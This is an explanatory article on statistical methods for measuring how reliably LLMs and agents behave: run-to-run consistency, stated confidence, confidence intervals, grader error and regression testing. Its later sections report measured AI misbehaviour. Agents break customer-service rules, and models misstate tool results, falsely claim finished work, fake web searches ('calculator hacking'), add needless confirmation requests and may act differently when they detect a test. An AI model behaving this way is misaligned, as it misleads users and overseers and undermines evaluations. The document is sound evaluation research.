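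On average across the 16 models, this method flagged 69% of the tasks with errors on one benchmark and 66% on the other. It also ranked the models in nearly the same order as a comparison with reference solutions did. The method flagged more of the tasks with errors when it used more programs per task or a higher temperature. With GPT-4o on the larger benchmark, it flagged 40% of them with two programs per task, 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the share from 54% to 81%.

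The method misses errors on which the runs agree. On the larger benchmark, the average error was 30% over all tasks and 19% on the tasks where the method found no disagreement. Valentin and colleagues state that their method never raises a false alarm, which is true as long as each input has exactly one correct output. For example, if a task description doesn't specify what to do with an empty list, two programs may handle it differently and both be acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that some benchmark tasks may be ambiguous and that the results may not carry over to more complex programs.

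The same condition limits the method for ordinary text. For example, the answers about Richard Feynman's birthplace differed, but all of them were right. A tester has to decide which differences count before using disagreement as evidence of error.

### The confidence a model states

Users can also ask a model how sure it is, but the reply is itself generated text and may have little to do with the chance that the answer is right. Both the stated confidence and the chance of a right answer are also distinct from the probability of the tokens. In the version of the Australian example with the scores swapped, the model outputs "Sydney" with probability 0.665, its chance of giving the right answer is 0.245, and it might well reply "95%" when asked how sure it is.

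Two properties make stated confidence useful. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Discrimination means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. To measure discrimination, a tester takes every pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculates the fraction in which the right answer had the higher confidence. This fraction is around one half if the confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

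A model can have either property without the other. If assistant B reports 90% confidence after every run, it is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which tenth of the answers to check. Assistant A could report 100% confidence on the 90 tasks it gets right and 0% on the others, and its user would then know which answers to trust.

Rabanser and colleagues combine calibration and discrimination in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. They subtract it from 1 so that higher is better. B always states 90% confidence and succeeds 90% of the time, so its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. It would get 0.91 out of 1 even though its confidence gives no warning of any particular failure. For this reason they also report calibration and discrimination separately.

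### A study of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied these measures and several others to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. They left out 24 other airline tasks that earlier researchers had found to contain errors such as wrong answer keys.

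Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The experimenters then varied the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
- A program interfered with 20% of the agent's calls to its tools, imitating timeouts and server errors.
- Another program changed the format of the tools' data, for example by renaming fields or writing dates differently.

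After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o read the records and looked for broken rules.

Outcome consistency was low for all models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the Brier measure, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA over the same period.

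Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA when only the wording of the question changed. On τ-bench, most of the strongest models handled rewording well. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline agent in τ-bench has few possible actions, so a slight misreading does little harm, whereas on GAIA it can start the agent on a completely different web search.

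The design of the tests may partly explain this contrast. According to the published pseudocode, the fault program itself retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. About one fault in ten would then reach the agent, affecting roughly 2% of all calls, so the test is mild. The rewordings also aren't always equivalent to the originals. One published example replaces a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands with one directly about Paris.

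Calibration improved clearly in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models, but nearly all the agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, a user who accepted only the highest-confidence answers would have done little better than one who picked answers at random, except with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Faulty answer keys can distort these results, because an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the experimenters removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, calibration improved for almost every agent.

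The newest models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The rules prohibited unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who pushed for an exception. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in all the models. Serious violations were rare, but Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score so that a good average can't hide them.

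The paper lists several limits. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the study used only one agent program for each. An LLM grader judged the rule violations and may itself be unreliable. The choice of measures and weights is partly subjective. The study ran its agents at temperature zero, which removes one source of variation, so agents that run at higher temperatures may be less reliable than the results suggest. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra, which got the same verdict in all 20 runs on 75% of the office tasks, compared with 34% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4. Those tasks come from a different benchmark, but the results suggest that consistency can change a lot between generations.

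### Does enough capability make reliability measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a model that is always right needs no separate measurement, since it is also perfectly consistent, but they say current models are far from that point on realistic tasks.

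The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. An assistant that succeeds 98% of the time has an outcome consistency of at least 0.92, no matter how its failures are spread across tasks. But small failure probabilities add up over many runs. If the assistant had a 98% chance of success on every task, it would succeed on 16 runs in a row only 72% of the time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models repeatedly on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The benchmark has 136 groups of four closely related questions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single runs correctly and solved every group at least once. But the estimated chance of getting all 16 runs right, four on each question in a group, averaged only 85.8%. If every question had a 97% chance of being answered correctly, that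 average would be about 61%, so the failures must be concentrated on certain questions. The benchmark includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so these figures don't show how often the models fail on easy questions in general.

Greater accuracy doesn't always bring greater reliability. On the office tasks, GPT-5.4 had a higher average than GPT-6 Astra, 65% against 58%, but GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks on every attempt, while GPT-5.4 did so for only 128. A company that needs the same task to work every day might reasonably prefer GPT-6 Astra despite its lower average.

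### Is consistency always desirable?

Someone asking for company name ideas doesn't want the same five names each time. Rabanser and colleagues agree that consistency can be a drawback in creative work, and suggest giving it less weight or leaving it out when applying their measures there. An agent that always follows the same steps may be easier to audit but worse at getting around an unexpected obstacle.

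This is a good reason not to demand identical text or steps, but outcome consistency requires neither. It compares whether runs pass or fail, so a naming assistant can produce different names on every run and still score 1 if every name meets the stated criterion, such as not already being used by a competitor. If the assistant suggests a competitor's name on one run in ten, its outcome consistency falls to 0.64, which matters even to a user who values variety.

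## Estimating a failure rate from a limited number of runs

A tester has to estimate a failure probability from a count of failures. If a model fails 2 out of 50 runs, its true failure probability could be as low as 1% or as high as 13%. More runs narrow this range, but only up to a point if they all cover the same few questions. Grading mistakes can also make the whole range too high or too low.

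### From a count to an interval

Take a single prompt with failure probability q. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next, the chance of exactly X failures in n runs follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X) = \binom{n}{X} q^X (1-q)^{n-X}$$

Assuming that runs are independent is reasonable when each one draws fresh random numbers and starts from a clean environment. The assumption fails under deterministic serving with a fixed seed, because every run repeats the first.

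The obvious estimate of q is the observed share of failures, $\hat q = X/n$. To show how far off it could be, testers usually add a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual textbook formula is

$$\hat q \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}}$$

The standard confidence interval for a failure rate relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few runs or few failures. If a prompt fails in 0 of 50 runs, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as if the tester had proved that the prompt never fails.

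In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known success rates and between 3 and 100 questions each, then counted how often each type of confidence interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, were also too narrow.

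The Wilson interval did well. It includes every rate q that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error comes from q itself instead of from $\hat q$. Solving for q gives

$$\frac{\hat q + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a failure rate only if, at that rate, the chance of seeing at least as many failures as were observed, or the chance of seeing at most that many, is below 2.5%.

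| Result | Textbook formula | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 50 runs | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 2 in 50 | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| 20 in 500 | 2.3% to 5.7% | 2.6% to 6.1% | 2.5% to 6.1% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Wilson or simple Bayesian interval, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. Their advice seems right for ordinary reporting. However, their simulation averaged over success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, while Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every rate. Someone who must show that a dangerous failure is rare might reasonably accept a slightly wider interval for that guarantee.

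### What a clean record shows

Suppose that a prompt produces no failures in n runs. The chance of this is $(1-q)^n$. To find the highest failure probability that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for q:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When a prompt produces no failures in n runs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, the limit is about 1%. A prompt that fails 1% of the time would produce no failures in 300 runs about 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

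The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, so its limit is 3/n, lower than the 3.7/n used for the 7.1% in the table. One failure raises the one-sided limit to about 4.7/n, so a tester who sees one failure in 300 runs can only say that the rate is probably below 1.6%.

A few runs without a failure put only a loose upper limit on the failure rate. With 95% confidence, three such runs, a common number in benchmarks, rule out only rates above 63%, and ten rule out rates above 26%. Showing that a rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, so testers need other methods for failures that rare.

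### Variation between questions and between runs

A test normally covers many questions, and its result can vary for two reasons. A different set of questions might have been harder or easier, and the same questions might have turned out differently on another run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard statistical treatment of this problem to LLM testing. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. With n questions and K runs on each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

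$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

Here $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the failure probabilities $q_i$ across questions, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average of $q_i(1-q_i)$, the variance of a single run on question $i$. Running each question more times shrinks only the second term.

In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes $V_{\text{between}}$ 1/12 and $V_{\text{within}}$ 1/6. With one run per question, the variance is their sum, 1/4. A second run halves the within-question term, so the variance falls by a third to 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. With four runs it is 1/8, half the original. More runs can't bring it below 1/12, so repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance.

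The proportions depend on the system. Assistant A, which always fails the same 10 of 100 tasks, has a $V_{\text{between}}$ of 0.09 and a $V_{\text{within}}$ of 0. Assistant B, which fails every task 10% of the time, has a $V_{\text{between}}$ of 0 and a $V_{\text{within}}$ of 0.09. Suppose a tester runs each assistant five times on all 100 tasks and treats the 500 results as independent. The tester would calculate a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of $\sqrt{0.09/500}$, or 1.3 percentage points, for both. This is correct for B, but A's four extra runs on each task only repeated the first, so its standard error is actually $\sqrt{0.09/100}$, or 3 points, more than twice what the tester calculated.

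The remedy is simple: average the runs on each question first, then calculate the standard error from the n averages.

Related questions cause the same problem as repeated runs. Some reading tests ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. Likewise, five rewordings of a customer's request don't count as five independent requests.

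All this assumes that the tester wants to know about questions outside the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the fixed questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. The two need different calculations of uncertainty, and $V_{\text{between}}$ drops out of the calculation for benchmark accuracy. Assistant A's failure rate on those 100 tasks is exactly 10%, but its failure rate on similar tasks could easily be 5% or 15%.

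### More questions or more runs?

If every run costs the same and new questions are free, running new questions is better than repeating old ones. With a fixed total of M runs and K runs per question, the variance is $(K\,V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}})/M$, which is smallest when K = 1. A company with thousands of logged customer requests and a cheap way to grade the answers can therefore estimate its average failure rate most precisely by running each request once.

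Questions are often expensive, though, because an expert has to write each one and work out how to grade it. If a new question costs $c_q$ and a run costs $c_r$, the number of runs per question that gives the most precision for the money is

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}\cdot\frac{c_q}{c_r}}$$

In Miller's example, the first ratio is 2. If a question costs $20 and a run costs 10 cents, the best K is $\sqrt{2 \times 200} = 20$. If a question costs 20 cents and a run still costs 10 cents, the best K is 2. For a system like assistant A, the first ratio is close to zero, so repeated runs are mostly wasted, at least for estimating the average. A tester has to run some questions more than once to find out which kind of system they are testing.

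Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation between runs, unless the system will be used at that lower temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half, and always gets it wrong if the chance was below. $V_{\text{within}}$ falls to zero, but $V_{\text{between}}$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs of the same questions cannot reduce it. The average score can also change. If the chances were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the model would score 67% at the original temperature and 75% at temperature zero.

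### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Safety tests often run each prompt only once or a few times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) stresses the model by running each prompt many times, with some runs at higher sampling temperatures. The method's name comes from electronics, where engineers heat or shake components to make weak ones fail sooner.

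The main experiment used 90 prompts based on the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and privacy violations. Four fairly small or old models answered them: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. In the shallow test, each model answered every prompt three times at temperature zero. In the deep test, each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

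On the shallow test, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989. On the deep test at temperature zero, Gemma failed in 19.5% of runs and GPT-OSS in 7.8%. The size of the gap depended heavily on what counted as a failure:

| Definition of failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
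| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide large differences in reliability, but extra runs can't explain most of the contrast between the shallow and deep tests. An average of three runs is noisier than an average of 100, but it isn't biased towards a better score. The shallow test gave 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for a harmless answer without an explicit refusal and nothing for the rest. Gemma scored 0.978 on that test, but applying the same points to the deep test's results gives about 0.88. The shallow test had 270 runs, so a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Something else probably differed between the two tests, perhaps the grading.

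Repeated runs help find prompts that fail occasionally. A prompt with a 2% failure probability has a 94% chance of passing all three runs in a set of three, but only a 13% chance of passing all 100 in a set of 100. As expected, for every model, fewer prompts passed every run in the deep test.

Raising the temperature did not reliably provoke failures. Three models' failure rates hardly changed, and GPT-OSS failed less often, about 3% of the time at a temperature of 0.8 compared with 8% at zero.

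Having 9,000 runs per model also makes the failure rates look more precise than they are. The standard error of Gemma's failure rate would be 0.4 percentage points if all the runs were independent, but 4.2 points if Gemma failed some prompts every time and the others never, because there are only 90 prompts. When comparing temperatures, Broadwater avoided treating the runs as independent by resampling whole prompts to calculate the intervals.

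### When the grader makes mistakes

Broadwater checked 100 of the grader's verdicts by hand and recommends also checking answers near the border between safe and not explicitly refusing. These checks matter most when failures are rare, because even a good grader can then produce more false alarms than real detections.

Suppose that a system fails in 1% of runs. The grader catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the good runs. Out of 10,000 runs:

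| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The observed failure rate is 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate, and 69% of the flags are false. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

If the grader's error rates are known, the tester can work backwards. Let s be the share of failures that the grader catches, f the share of good runs that it wrongly flags, and r the observed rate. Then $r = sq + f(1-q)$, and solving for q gives

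$$q = \frac{r-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.0288-0.02}{0.90-0.02} = 0.01$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. The paper estimates s and f from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both humans and the grader have judged, and widens the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates.

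For rare failures, that extra uncertainty can be larger than the estimated failure rate. Suppose the calibration set contains 200 good runs and the grader wrongly flags 4 of them. The estimate of f is 2%, but its Wilson interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. If f is really 0.8%, the corrected failure rate is about 2.3%. If f is above 2.88%, the formula gives a negative number. Even with unlimited test runs and exact knowledge of s, the standard error of the corrected rate would be 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself.

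Reducing that to 0.2 points would take about 6,200 hand-labelled good runs. With the same amount of reading, people could count the failures in a random sample of 6,200 and get a standard error of about 0.13 points without the grader. Checking only the flagged runs takes less work. Reading 288 outputs would remove the 198 false alarms and leave 90 confirmed failures, a rate of 0.9%. The 10 failures the grader missed are among the 9,712 unflagged runs, so 0.9% is too low, and correcting it requires knowing s.

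Other corrections can be more stable. Prediction-powered inference starts from the failure rate in a hand-labelled sample of the system's own outputs, then adjusts it by how the grader's verdicts on that sample differ from its verdicts on the rest. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the methods on real pairs of models. In some cases, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always did, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, which is close to useless. The prediction-powered intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide.

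Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting s − f, known as Youden's J, because the correction divides by J and becomes unstable when J is small. This is sensible, but a high J doesn't guarantee that the correction works. In the example above, J is 0.88 and the correction still fails because false alarms outnumber real failures.

Fiedler also warns against using one calibration set for two models. Suppose two versions of a system both fail 1% of the time, but the grader wrongly flags 2% of the old version's good runs and 3% of the new version's, perhaps because the new one writes longer answers. Correcting both with the grader's error rates on the old version gives estimated failure rates of 1% for the old version and 2.1% for the new. In a comparison of two models on biology questions, Fiedler found that a shared calibration could make the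 worse model look better, with apparent confidence.

### Comparing two versions of a system

Changing the prompt, model or tools creates a new system. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) advise retesting whatever the change affects, since the earlier evidence may no longer hold. The tester then wants to know whether the new version fails more often than the old one.

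The best way to compare the failure rates of two versions of a model is to run both on the same questions and compare the results question by question. Hard questions tend to be hard for both versions, so much of the variation between questions cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for models that solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Comparing two separate averages reliably detects a difference between models only if it is at least 11 percentage points. Pairing the results lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

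Wang measured these sources of variation on many benchmarks. In paired comparisons, the variation between runs was usually larger than the remaining variation between questions. Adding runs per question therefore often helps more when comparing two versions than when estimating the failure rate of one. Wang's data came only from tests of correctness, so the pattern may not hold for safety failures.

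Miller gives a formula for planning such a comparison. In an example with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest difference that the test can detect 80% of the time from 13.2 points to 7.5. These figures are slightly off because Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models, which should halve the variance between questions, but reduces that variance by only a third. The correct figures are about 12.9 and 6.8, so repetition helps slightly more than the example suggests.

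When each version has run once on every question, the simplest paired test looks only at the verdicts that changed. Let b be the number of questions that went from pass to fail, and c the number that went from fail to pass. If the new version is no worse, each change is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of at least b changes for the worse is then

$$\sum_{j=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{j}\Big/2^{\,b+c}$$

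This is the exact one-sided version of McNemar's test, which Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend for LLMs in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. Suppose that failures on 500 questions rise from 20 to 26 because 9 questions got worse and 3 got better. If nothing has really changed, the chance of a result at least this lopsided is 7.3%, so the evidence for a regression is weak. If only one verdict changes, and it changes for the worse (b = 1, c = 0), the chance is 50%. When no questions get better, at least five must get worse for the chance to fall below 5%.

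Kübler and colleagues also ran the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, twice on 25,282 questions with the same command. The verdict changed on 1.31% of them, about 330 questions, while accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. At that rate, about 13 verdicts would change in a suite of 1,000 questions even if the system stayed the same. A team that treated each new failure as a bug would waste a lot of time.

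The number of changed verdicts, even when large, is a poor guide to whether accuracy fell. Two compressed versions of the model each changed the verdict on about 9% of the questions. In one, about as many verdicts went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and accuracy stayed the same. The other lost 0.79 points, and the chance of a drop like that without a real decline was about 1 in 60,000. On a larger model, the test detected a drop of 0.3 points. A version that passes the test may still be slightly worse, so it helps to also report a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy.

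A tester who suspects that a question has regressed can rerun it on both versions. Suppose the old version fails in 0 of 20 runs and the new version in 8 of 20. If both had the same failure probability, a split that extreme would happen only about 0.2% of the time, while one as extreme as 1 failure against 3 would happen about 30% of the time. The tester should leave out the run that raised the suspicion, because they chose the question on the basis of that failure. Testing hundreds of questions this way will also produce some apparent regressions by chance.

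One failure can still matter, because it proves that this kind of failure is possible. If the new version refunds the wrong customer in a single run, the team should find out why, but the old version may have been doing it just as often.

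## Which inputs a failure rate describes and which conditions raise it

A tester can measure a failure rate precisely and still misjudge how often customers will see a failure, because customers may send different inputs from the ones in the test. To see how much this matters, sort the inputs by condition, such as the kind of request, the language or the length of the conversation. As with single inputs, the failure rate is a weighted average: if condition c accounts for a share $w_c$ of the inputs and the system fails at rate $r_c$ under it, then

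$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_c w_c\,r_c$$

A system's operational profile is the share of each kind of input it receives in real use. Comparing the failure rates for each kind shows the trigger conditions, which are those under which the system fails more often.

Take a customer-service agent that handles three kinds of request, with invented figures:

| Request | Failure rate | Share of ordinary traffic | Share of a hard test set |
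|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| Refund to one card | 5% | 8% | 30% |
| Refund split between a card and a voucher | 30% | 2% | 60% |
| Overall failure rate | | 1.9% | 19.6% |

The same agent fails ten times as often on the test set as on ordinary traffic, because the test set is a collection of requests that agents tend to get wrong. Split refunds make up 2% of ordinary traffic but account for about a third of its failures. Order-status questions have the lowest failure rate but still account for nearly half of the failures because they are so common.

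Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes two purposes of testing. Debug testing looks for faults to fix, so it favours difficult and suspicious cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail in use, so its inputs have to resemble real ones. Zhao illustrates the difference with a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

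Two people can also get different failure rates from the same model if they use it for different mixes of tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure, given an operating profile, which is the mix of tasks the model will face. In the paper's evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Someone whose work is 80% like the easier test and 20% like the harder one would see a failure rate of about 16% and have a 41% chance of completing five tasks without a failure. With the proportions reversed, the failure rate would be 38% and the chance 9%.

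### Getting a rate in use from a hard test set

A hard test set can still give a rate in use if the tester knows the shares. Multiplying each measured rate in the table by its share of ordinary traffic gives 1.9% again. Zhao mentions a general version of this called importance sampling, which weights each result by how common the input is in use compared with the test:

$$\text{rate in use} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P_{\text{use}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{test}}(x_i)}\,y_i$$

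Here $y_i$ is 1 if the run on input $x_i$ fails and 0 otherwise. A failed split refund counts as 0.02/0.60, or one thirtieth, of a failure, and a failed order-status question counts as nine.

That factor of nine makes the estimate imprecise. A test set of 500 requests has only 50 order-status questions, and most likely none or one of them will fail. The standard error of the reweighted rate is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for 500 random requests from ordinary traffic. But those 500 random requests would include only about ten split refunds, too few to measure the failure rate in the worst condition.

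Reweighting also assumes that the split refunds in the test resemble the ones customers ask for. If the test's builder kept only the most confusing examples, the 30% failure rate is too high for real requests, and changing the group's weight won't correct it.

### The same model on hard prompts and in ordinary use

OpenAI has published both kinds of rate for the same models. Its Challenging Prompts tests consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compare the results with failure rates in ChatGPT. These are some of the figures for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026:

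| Forbidden content | Failure rate on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The rate on hard prompts is about 60 times the rate in use for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence, so no single factor would convert one rate to the other. The model failed more often on the violence prompts than on the sexual-content prompts, but in use sexual content was eight times as common as violence. The model produced no extremist content on the hard prompts, although it produced some in use.

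### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues developed Deployment Simulation to forecast, before a release, how often a new model will fail in use. They take conversations that users had with the current model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An LLM grader with a separate prompt for each kind of failure then counts the bad replies. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast. This method copies the operating profile instead of estimating it, so a kind of request that makes up 2% of traffic also makes up about 2% of the test.

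The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven involve forbidden or harmful content, and most of the others involve deception, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished work. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, software developers' traffic and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

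Replayed conversations also look real to a model. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently, so being tested is a separate condition, present in almost all conventional test conversations but very few real ones.

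### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first checked whether Deployment Simulation could predict if a failure would become more or less common. They could compare it with the hard prompts in 27 cases, covering nine content categories over three releases. The failure rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. Deployment Simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

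Three of the hard prompts' six misses involved extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not show whether the failure rate rose or fell. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7, a much smaller gap. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times.

The method also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. It takes much less work to assume that the new model will fail exactly as often as the last one, and for GPT-5.4 the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories.

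For the formal comparison, the researchers used a score that measures how surprising the real count is under the forecast. If a failure occurs in K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is

$$-\left[\frac{K}{N}\ln p + \left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

and lower is better. Averaged over the 20 categories, the simulation scored slightly worse than the previous rates, so the study found no overall gain (p = 0.66). A few common failures dominate this average:

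| Failures per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in misstated tool results almost exactly, but it also predicted a large drop in invented facts, which actually rose. These two categories nearly cancel out in the average, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

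Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation was closer than a no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is weaker evidence than it looks because selecting categories that changed puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change. The simulation was closer in only 3 of the other 9 categories. It was more accurate than rate estimates from the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

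The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Users' requests were then the same in the replay and in real use, so a large difference in failure rates had to come from the replay software. The software turned out to be the main source of the biggest errors. With perfect replay software, the worst error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5. In the weighted sum, the shares were roughly right, but some of the rates were wrong because the model was working in a slightly different environment. The researchers mainly suspect a mismatch, since fixed, in the software that generates the replies.

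Calculator hacking also provides some evidence for the method. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search through that model's replayed conversations would have found it before release. This is only one example, though, and the failure was fairly common.

Agents are harder to replay because they change files and send requests to other systems. The researchers replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using another LLM to imitate the tools. When that LLM could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool results, a GPT-5.4 judge could no longer tell the replayed sessions from the real ones.

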